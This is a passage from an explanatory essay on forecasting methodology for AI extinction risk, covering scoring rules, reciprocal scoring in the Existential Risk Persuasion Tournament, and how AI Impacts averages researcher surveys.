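| Questions needed (1.645² × variance / advantage²) | 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000 | 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000 |
| Of which below the floor | about 1,080 | about 810 |

Sharing the questions therefore cuts the requirement by a factor of about 20,000 under the log score and over 20 million under the Brier score. The Brier score goes from having the larger requirement to having the smaller one. F's advantage is far smaller under the Brier score, but so is the noise left after the identical forecasts cancel.

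The bell curve is only a rough approximation here because so few of the rare events happen. We should expect about five events among the 1,080 questions below the floor, and about four among the 810. A calculation that allows for this puts F ahead about 93 per cent of the time instead of 95. To reach 95 per cent, F would need roughly 140,000 shared questions under the log score and 100,000 under the Brier score.

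Narayanan and Kapoor accept that readers may "quibble with the assumptions", but say that a systematic tendency to overestimate tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Changing one assumption makes it detectable in principle, but a hundred thousand questions is still far more than any human forecaster could answer carefully. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers answered 380 questions over four years. If the true probabilities had been evenly spread, about four would have been below 1 per cent.

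### What this leaves of the claim about extinction

A scorer who suspects that G never goes below 1 per cent could test this with about a thousand questions on rare events, such as whether a particular volcano will erupt this month or a particular bank will fail this year. The scorer wouldn't need to ask the other 99 per cent of the questions.

For risks as small as one in a million, even fewer questions would be enough to discredit a forecast of 1 per cent. If 1 per cent were right for each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none of them happened would be only 5 per cent, so after 300 such questions and no events, G's forecasts would look too high. Showing that one in 10,000 was too high would take about 30,000 questions. The number of questions needed depends on the forecast being tested, not on how small the true risk is.

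No comparable set of questions exists for human extinction from AI, and accidents at chemical plants are a poor substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point separately when they discuss reference classes, the sets of past events from which people estimate a risk. They say a good record on elections wouldn't make us believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Their case against trusting anyone's extinction forecast therefore depends on the lack of relevant questions, and the calculation about F and G adds little to it.

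Other rare events might still provide some evidence. In the thought experiment, G applies the floor to everything. If a real forecaster did the same with volcanoes and banks, we would have reason to doubt their 1 per cent for AI too. But a forecaster could be accurate about volcanoes and still know nothing about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor say scores are "extremely sensitive" to underestimated tail risks, unlike overestimated ones, because a forecast of zero for an event that happens gets an infinite log loss. Suppose a third forecaster, H, says zero whenever the true probability is below 1 per cent. One such event is enough to ruin H's record, but if the true probabilities are evenly spread, it takes about 60,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Until then, H scores better than F. H's habit is penalised far more harshly than G's, but exposing it still takes almost half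 as many questions.

Statisticians sometimes estimate rare risks without using anyone's forecasting record. Astronomers, for example, can work out how often large asteroid impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with events beyond the range of past data, provides methods for this kind of extrapolation.

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, has argued that such methods are more rigorous than forecasting contests. *False Dichotomy Alert*, a 2022 defence of research on superforecasters, objects to his calling that research a "masquerade", a word it takes to suggest fraud. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues replied that expert judgement fails to reflect tail risk and that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods used to assess it. Narayanan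 and Kapoor agree that extrapolation works for asteroids, which are a purely physical system, but say it can't be extended to AI, where the unknowns concern technology and government.

### Rules that care more about small probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that "no scoring rule adequately penalizes" overestimating tail risks. That is a reasonable complaint about the Brier score, but some other proper rules penalise this mistake heavily.

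Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, describe a way to build them. The designer chooses a weight *w*(*t*) for every probability *t* between 0 and 1. The weight determines how much it matters that a forecaster is on the right side of *t*. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says a higher number *f*, the expected extra loss is

∫ (*t* − *p*) *w*(*t*) d*t*, taken from *p* to *f*

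With equal weights everywhere, this is the Brier score, apart from a factor of two. The log score has *w*(*t*) = 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is large near 0 and 1. Both belong to what statisticians call the beta family:

*w*(*t*) = *t*^(α − 1) × (1 − *t*)^(β − 1)

The Brier score has α = β = 1, and the log score has α = β = 0. When α is smaller than β, the rule emphasizes low probabilities more. Merkle and Steyvers try one such rule, with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45. The family also includes more extreme rules, such as the one with α = −0.5 and β = 1.

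The next table compares the four rules. The middle column shows the mistake that, when the right forecast is 50 per cent, has the same expected penalty as saying 1 per cent when the right forecast is one in a million. The last column gives the number of shared questions needed to tell F from G, using the bell-curve approximation.

| Rule | Equivalent mistake at 50 per cent | Shared questions needed |
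|---|---|---|
| Brier | Saying 51 | 80,000 |
| α = 0.4, β = 3.45 | Saying 61 | 90,000 |
| Log | Saying 57 | 110,000 |
| α = −0.5, β = 1 | Worse than saying 100 | 160,000 |

Under the last rule, inflating a one-in-a-million risk to 1 per cent is a worse mistake than declaring a coin toss certain to land heads. A designer can make the penalty for such errors as large as they like and still give forecasters a reason to be honest. The claim that no rule penalises these errors adequately is therefore wrong if it refers to the size of the penalty.

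Yet the heavier penalty doesn't make G easier to detect when the forecasters share questions. A rule that puts more weight on small probabilities also penalizes F more when a rare event happens, so the noise grows along with the advantage. By the same approximation, no proper rule can reduce the number of shared questions needed below about 54,000, because the rare events provide limited information. Extra weight helps much more when F and G answer different questions. The last rule in the table would reduce the number of forecasts needed from 2 billion under the log score to about 24 million.

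A weighted rule can still correct the fault in the election forecaster example by making a poor record on rare events count for more in the overall score. But the choice of weights can change how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 members of the public who had forecast world events with the crowd's average forecast. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them. Under the rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, just over half. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change but gave low probabilities to some upheavals that then happened, which this rule penalises heavily. Emphasising small probabilities also penalises alarmists, but in these data it mostly hurt the crowd's average for understating the chance of change.

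Merkle and Steyvers add that a rule can be strictly proper yet "practically non-strict", meaning that quite different forecasts receive almost the same score. Under their rule, this is true of forecasts from about 70 to 100 per cent. The term also fits the Brier score for probabilities below 1 per cent, although they don't apply it there. They suggest choosing a rule according to how bad false alarms are relative to missed events. For human extinction, people disagree about how bad each would be, so they would probably disagree about the rule too.

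### Should an unsure forecaster report the high end?

Because underestimates are penalised so harshly, Narayanan and Kapoor say, a forecaster who has only a range of estimates for AI risk should rationally "go with the higher end". If forecasters follow this advice, published figures will be too high even when nobody intends to alarm people. But Narayanan and Kapoor add, in a footnote to that advice, that proper scoring rules encourage such a forecaster to report the mean.

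The footnote is right for a forecaster who can assign weights to the figures in the range and wants the lowest expected loss. Suppose someone gives equal weight to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, which have a mean of about 2.8 per cent. The table shows how much reporting a figure other than the mean would add to this person's expected log loss.

| Report (per cent) | Added expected log loss |
|---|---|
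| 0.01 | 0.129 |
| 0.1 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 2.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.039 |

Reporting the high end is better than reporting 0.1 per cent but worse than reporting 1 per cent. The expected loss already accounts for the asymmetry that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, because it multiplies the large loss by the small chance of suffering it. The penalty is infinite only for a forecast of exactly zero, which a forecaster can avoid without going anywhere near 10 per cent.

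For a range below 50 per cent, the advice in the main text is right if the forecaster guards against the worst expected loss instead of weighting the possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor don't state this assumption, and a harsh penalty for underestimates isn't enough to justify it.

They also suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a "true belief". In the example, the median lies between 0.1 and 1 per cent, well below the mean of 2.8 per cent. But the mean is the chance of the event implied by the forecaster's own weights, and an insurer who set premiums by the median would expect to lose money. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, its highest values dominate the mean, so an honest forecast can look alarming even though most of the probabilities behind it are small.

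### Hickman's reply

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a Metaculus employee's personal response to the essay, appeared less than a month later. It doesn't dispute the calculation about F and G, but argues that probabilities can be useful even for events without a clear reference class. Words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, and people interpret them very differently.

Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 per cent. Each considers how an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would change their estimate. The first thinks such an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it did. The second gives it an 80 per cent chance and would move only to 10.2 per cent. They can compare these changes to see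 where they disagree without waiting for a catastrophe.

But the first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk they started with. This mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying". However, a consistent set of beliefs can still be inaccurate.

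Hickman also thinks records on short-range forecasts matter. If people are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress, we may have reason to doubt them when they call AI hype. As an example of useful forecasting, Hickman describes a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The community's probability was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent about two weeks before the invasion, when some published articles were still predicting that Russia would not invade. This reflects well on the site, but we can't tell from one question in the middle of the scale how well its members handle risks below 1 per cent.

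Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They support forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on particular tests or effects on jobs, and think success on these is evidence that a forecaster will do well on similar questions later. They disagree with Hickman about whether it is also evidence that the forecaster will do well on extinction. Hickman thinks a good record on AI progress suggests that the forecaster understands what drives it. That seems a reasonable basis for trusting a forecast of when AI will be able to do a certain job, but less so for a forecast of whether people could control a system far more capable than any yet built.

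The two sides also draw different conclusions for governments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. In a footnote they acknowledge that forecasters may underestimate the risk as well as exaggerate it, but they set that possibility aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, who must justify their figures. If scores can't be used to detect inflated estimates of extinction risk, they can't be used to show that the true risk is small either. Hickman suggests asking policymakers how much risk they would find unacceptable, and looking for warning signs of a catastrophe.

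### Later answers

Narayanan and Kapoor have since tried to argue about AI without such probabilities. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe what they regard as the median outcome. They say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but have made predictions that people can use to judge whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy and to prepare for catastrophes mainly by building resilience.

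The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a repeating loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems will make the pair's judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant. Unlike a probability of extinction, a forecast that this loop will begin within ten years is something people should be able to score, provided the two sides first agree on what would count as its beginning.

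## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, and experts on threats to humanity. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade each other, and whether those who were accurate about the next few years held different views about the rest of the century. Many of the questions could not be answered for decades, so the organisers needed a way to pay people for forecasts that nobody could yet check.

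### Who took part and what they did

The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for volunteers issued by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team, listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main subjects, over periods of under 3 years, 10 years and more than 30 years. The institute counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59. The counts probably differ because many questions covered several dates.

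The tournament ran over four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then superforecasters and experts debated in separate online groups. After that, each superforecaster group merged with a group of experts, who saw things differently, and the members debated again before revising their forecasts.

For an event such as human extinction by 2100, each person gave a single probability and could not answer with a range such as "10 to 90 per cent". For a quantity, such as the best score of any AI system on a mathematics test, they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, which show both the centre and the width of the forecast.

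The institute offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Paying people to predict each other's forecasts is called reciprocal scoring.

### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the method for questions that nobody can answer in time, or at all. It works like this:

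1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same quantity or probability.
3. The organisers find each team's median forecast.
4. They pay each person according to the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other team's median. A smaller distance earns a larger prize.

Suppose the question is the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the five members of one team say 0.1, 0.3, 1, 4 and 15 per cent. Their median is 1 per cent. Members of the other team are scored on the squared distance from that median, in percentage points, so someone who says 2 per cent has a loss of 1 and someone who says 5 per cent has a loss of 16. The organisers can pay both of them the same day instead of waiting until 2100.

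Nadia, who is also on the second team, believes the risk is 10 per cent but expects the first team's median to be 1. If she is right about the median, her honest answer has a loss of 81, and an answer of 1 per cent has no loss at all. If she thinks the median is equally likely to be 1 or 3, her best answer is 2. Her expected loss is

(*f* − *m*)² + *v*

where *f* is her forecast, *m* is the median she expects on average and *v* is the variance that reflects her uncertainty about it. As with the expected Brier loss, she can change only the first part, so she does best by reporting *m*. Reciprocal scoring is therefore strictly proper as a test of what Nadia thinks the other team will say, but not as a test of what she thinks about extinction.

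The method pulls forecasts towards the expected consensus rather than towards 50 per cent, so it doesn't favour hedging in the usual sense. Nadia, who believes the risk is 10 per cent, gains by reporting 1 per cent, which makes her look more confident of survival than she is. A colleague who believes the risk is one in a million also gains by reporting 1 per cent, and so looks less confident than they are.

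### The designers' defence

Karger and colleagues concede that their method is "not knave-proof", but argue that the best way to predict careful people's answers is to do the same careful work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to converge on.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may agree on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can lazily say zero, search the internet and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three agree, any of these answers is stable, since nobody gains by changing alone. But if the other two know that at least one person will always build the model, and that anyone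 who builds it will get the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable choice.

They also give a model in which forecasters care about being right as well as about the prize. The best report in that model is

(*α* × own estimate of the truth + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

where *α* is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. Everyone in the model receives an independent clue that is right on average, and has no other information. A forecaster's own clue is then also their best guess of what the others will say, so the two parts of the formula are equal and the honest report is best.

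This holds only if nobody can foresee that the others will be wrong. Karger and colleagues think forecasters with strong records are unlikely to expect one another to share a bias. They also consider a forecaster who has read an obscure article that the other team may have missed. If each of that team's 50 members has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so the forecaster can safely use the article.

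That addresses the worry about private information better than the worry about disagreement. Nadia may know that everyone on the other team has read what she has read and still thinks the danger is remote. The tournament was designed to bring together two groups with different views, so many people could expect such a disagreement.

The tournament reduced this problem by asking people to give their own forecasts and to predict other people's. Nadia could give 10 per cent as her own view, predict a median of 1 per cent for the others, and do well on the prediction without misstating what she believed. But the reward for predicting the others gave her no direct reason to think harder about her own forecast.

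### Trials of the method

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers, such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the actual outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win the prizes only through a random draw.

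The researchers scored each person's median by its squared error, on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower is better. The typical score was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 for people rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On questions a few weeks ahead, rewarding people for matching a panel of good forecasters therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for matching the outcomes.

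A second measure added up the squared distance from each of the five percentiles to the true value, which makes it improper. The people rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse on it, at −0.51 against −0.61. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as the percentiles for New York's temperature, and the true value is 75. That forecaster loses 1,125, while someone who absurdly gave 80 degrees for all five percentiles would lose only 125. The measure penalises forecasters for honestly giving wide ranges, so the group with the worse score may simply have given wider ones.

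In the Covid-19 policy trial in August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters how many Americans would die of the disease in 2020, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 single policies and two combinations. Nobody could ever check most of these answers, because the government wasn't going to try each policy in turn.

The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies by deaths prevented in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, with a median forecast of more than 40,000. Later studies supported some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The evidence was weaker for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters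 had ranked as the most effective single policy.

Agreement between the teams is only modest evidence of accuracy, because the scoring rewarded agreement and both teams could read the same epidemiological models. Both teams also forecast too few deaths on the question with a known answer. The median forecast for 2020, assuming no change of policy, was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. That count was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so their ranges were wide enough to include it.

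In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed, even though the payments didn't strictly require it. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their forecasts differed from their beliefs by about 15 per cent on average. These experienced forecasters may have expected their rivals to think as they did. Forecasters are less likely to expect that when the subject is extinction.

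### Extinction forecasts that nobody can score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results of the tournament. The table shows median probabilities, in per cent, for events by 2100. The experts in each row specialise in the relevant risks.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9 | 20 |
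| Human extinction from any cause | 1 | 6 |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38 | 3 |

Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI, with the typical expert giving extinction from AI about eight times the probability that the typical superforecaster did. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

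These figures can't be scored for accuracy now, and they can't be scored fairly in 2100 either. If humanity survives, the log loss will be 0.004 for a forecast of 0.38 per cent and 0.030 for a forecast of 3 per cent. If AI has killed everyone, the losses would be 5.6 and 3.5, but nobody would be left to calculate them. Since only survival can be scored, a forecaster who wanted the best score in 2100 should say zero, whatever they believed. Savage's oil geologist had the reverse problem, because the company could check only the optimistic forecasts.

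Reciprocal scoring can't show which group is right either. The people who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better judges in general, or they may have found the others easier to predict because more of the others shared their low estimates. Participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which fits the second explanation.

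The figures may also depend on how the organisers asked the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already considered the risks. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says they "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

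The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. According to commenters on the announcement, 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The commenters also said that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which extinction is a prominent concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. *The Returns to Science* still treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, while acknowledging that they may be wrong.

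Karger also describes a follow-up with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their estimates. The organisers then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. Even the best of these was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

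Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a set of disasters that included extinction at 30 per cent over the next 1,000 years, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Someone with a firm forecast for this century may therefore be quite unsure about the longer run.

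### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened, and the institute's shorter account, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, summarises the results.

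The institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve. This difference wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts could beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

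The institute found that the correlations between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates of risk were all close to zero. This removes one common argument for the lower extinction figures, that they come from people with better forecasting records.

The tournament doesn't prove that accuracy and long-range views are unrelated. Scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, especially when several questions concern the same trend, and luck weakens any measured correlation. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, the measured correlation would be about 0.15, roughly the smallest we could reliably distinguish from zero with 169 people.

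*What did forecasters get right and wrong* presents the result as limited evidence about whose long-range views deserve trust. A stronger correlation wouldn't have answered Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to forecasting extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts a similar limit for forecasts of human-level AI and recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away.

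### Did wider forecasts win on AI?

The experts did much better than the superforecasters on AI. Participants forecast the best scores AI would get on MATH (mathematics contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). They also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved, and the corresponding log score.

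| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' log score | Superforecasters' log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 2.45 | 3.77 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters' log losses are about 1 higher on average. These forecasts were made in an earlier period of AI. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of far harder problems, later rose from 2 per cent to about 41 per cent over roughly the year covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

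The log scores measure how surprised each group should have been, but a fair comparison would need each group's whole forecast distribution. For the three tests, the probabilities appear to be the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved. This method doesn't penalise forecasts for being too high, so anyone who had predicted a perfect score on every test would have a log loss of zero.

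The experts might have done better because their ranges were wider, and so extended to higher scores, or because their ranges were centred higher. The evidence favours the second explanation for MATH and MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt found that, in the tournament's forecasts for 2024 on both tests, the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was narrower for the AI experts than for the superforecasters.

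The 2024 results weren't in yet, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's forecast from August 2023 as a stand-in. It gave the following chances that the result would exceed each group's 95th percentile:

| Test | Above the experts' 95th percentile | Above the superforecasters' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 15% | 25% |
| MMLU | 30% | 50% |

The chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile was lower on both tests, so that percentile must have been higher. But the percentile was also closer to the experts' median, so their median must have been higher too. The experts therefore gained by expecting more progress, not by giving wider forecasts.

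For MATH, Steinhardt puts the experts' median at about 80 per cent and their 95th percentile at 95 per cent. The next table compares the experts' forecast with three invented ones, assuming that the final score is 88 per cent and that each forecast follows a bell curve. The last column gives the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution.

| Median | 95th percentile | Chance of 88 or more | CRPS |
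|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 85 | 2% | 13.0 |
| 70 | 90 | 7% | 11.9 |
| 80 | 95 (experts) | 19% | 4.8 |
| 80 | 100 | 26% | 4.9 |

Widening the forecasts centred on 70 helps, but much less than moving their centre to 80. Widening the forecasts centred on 80 raises the probability they give to 88 or more, but makes their CRPS slightly worse. Judging forecasts by the probability they gave to what AI achieved can therefore make a wider forecast look better when a proper score would not.

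Steinhardt's comparison doesn't cover QuALITY, so a higher centre is only the likely explanation there. The experts' range was also higher and narrower on another AI question, which asked how fast the efficiency of training image-recognition systems would improve. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports 90 per cent ranges that convert to annual growth of about 41 to 70 per cent for the experts and 23 to 58 per cent for the superforecasters.

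The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH were firm but too low. At the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55 per cent. Minerva raised the best score from about 7 per cent to 50 shortly before or after each person answered. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. Steinhardt notes that some of the experts may have done better at first simply because they had already heard about Minerva.

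The width of a forecast still mattered in the tails. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH had almost the same median as the experts', but its 95th percentile was 97.5, and Metaculus gave only a 7 per cent chance of a higher result. He credits this to practice at calibration, and says most beginners underestimate how wide a 95 per cent interval needs to be. By this test, the experts had the right median but were somewhat overconfident about the highest scores.

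Neither wider nor narrower forecasts were always better. Steinhardt also assessed forecasts for June 2023 from Hypermind, another forecasting site. On MATH, Hypermind's range was narrower than his and contained the result, so he judged its forecast better than his own. On MMLU, the result fell far outside Hypermind's range, and he judged its forecast much worse.

The experts expected more progress on climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32, but the actual figure was 0.01. The forecasts erred in opposite directions on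 different subjects, which may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. The superforecasters' log loss will be 0.08 lower than the experts' if he hasn't and 2.2 higher if he has. Their firmer forecast therefore has the better expected score only if the true probability is below about 3.7 per cent.

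## Expert surveys and scenarios on the pace of AI

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers when machines will outperform people at everything. It combines their answers into one curve that climbs slowly over many decades. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, instead gives a single month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Readers can't tell from either one how sure any individual contributor was, though the curve suggests great uncertainty and the story suggests great confidence.

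### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the main results. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

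The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives only three estimates. Some estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, while others estimate the probability after fixed numbers of years.

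AI Impacts then finds the gamma distribution that best fits each person's three points. Gamma distributions start at zero and can have a long tail to the right, which suits a waiting time. The fitted curve gives a probability for every year, including years the person never considered, so its far end depends as much on the formula as on the respondent's answers. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year and reports the year when this average reaches 50 per cent, which is 2042 in the latest survey.

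The table shows three invented researchers whose curves are gamma distributions, with the number of years until each probability.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Gap from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 4.4 | 9.2 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| Beth | 8.7 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Carla | 26.2 | 55.1 | 100.2 | 74.0 |
| Average curve | 6.4 | 18.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 |

The average curve is much wider than Amir's or Beth's because it has to cover both Amir's early dates and Carla's late ones. In general,

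variance of the average curve = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Here individual uncertainty contributes about 342 to the variance and disagreement between the three people contributes about 467, which is more than half. Someone who saw only the average curve might think that each AI researcher was very unsure, but Amir is fairly confident that the machines will arrive within 17 years.

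Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities would give a narrower range. The 10 per cent point would be 13 years away and the 90 per cent point 50 years, a gap of 37 years, which is the average of the three gaps.

### Does the wide average score better?

Amir gives a 57 per cent chance that the machines will arrive within ten years, Beth gives 14 and Carla 0.5. Their average is 24. If the machines haven't arrived by then, the three people's Brier losses average 0.114, while the average forecast loses only 0.057. If the machines have arrived, the figures are 0.638 and 0.581. Averaging reduces the loss by 0.057 either way, because for any yes-or-no question

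average loss of the forecasters = loss of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every date, so the same is true of whole curves. A wide curve made by averaging several others always scores at least as well as those curves do on average, though the best of them may still beat it.

The average forecast can also be wider than the evidence justifies. In the rain example, Tom's forecasts of 90 or 10 per cent and Ruth's constant 30 were both perfectly calibrated. Their average is 60 per cent when Tom says 90 and 20 per cent when he says 10, so it is underconfident in both cases. Its Brier loss is 0.12, which is better than the mean of Tom's and Ruth's losses (0.15) but worse than Tom's alone (0.09).

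Experts' own ranges tend to be too narrow, so the extra width may correct for that here. We can't check whether it does for a milestone that will happen only once.

### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The average curve for that question reaches 50 per cent in 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, so the date for occupations ought to be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents receive random subsets of the questions, so the gap is unlikely to come from different views among the people who answered each one. The survey team says the reason for the gap is unclear.

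The gap already existed in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the two dates were then 2047 and 2116. The dates also depend on how people give their answers. In the first survey, people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied later dates than people who named the years themselves.

If machines passed both tests in 2050, the 50 per cent date would be off by eight years for one question and 48 for the other, even though the same population of researchers answered both. A scorer would also need to decide when the event had happened. The definition includes the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so machines could pass the test while people still held most of the jobs.

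The 50 per cent date has also moved between surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The 12-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is a reason to treat the curve as a record of opinion at one moment.

The choice of average matters for single probabilities as well. Respondents to the latest survey estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3 per cent. According to Portfolio, 26 per cent of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

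### The LEAP panel

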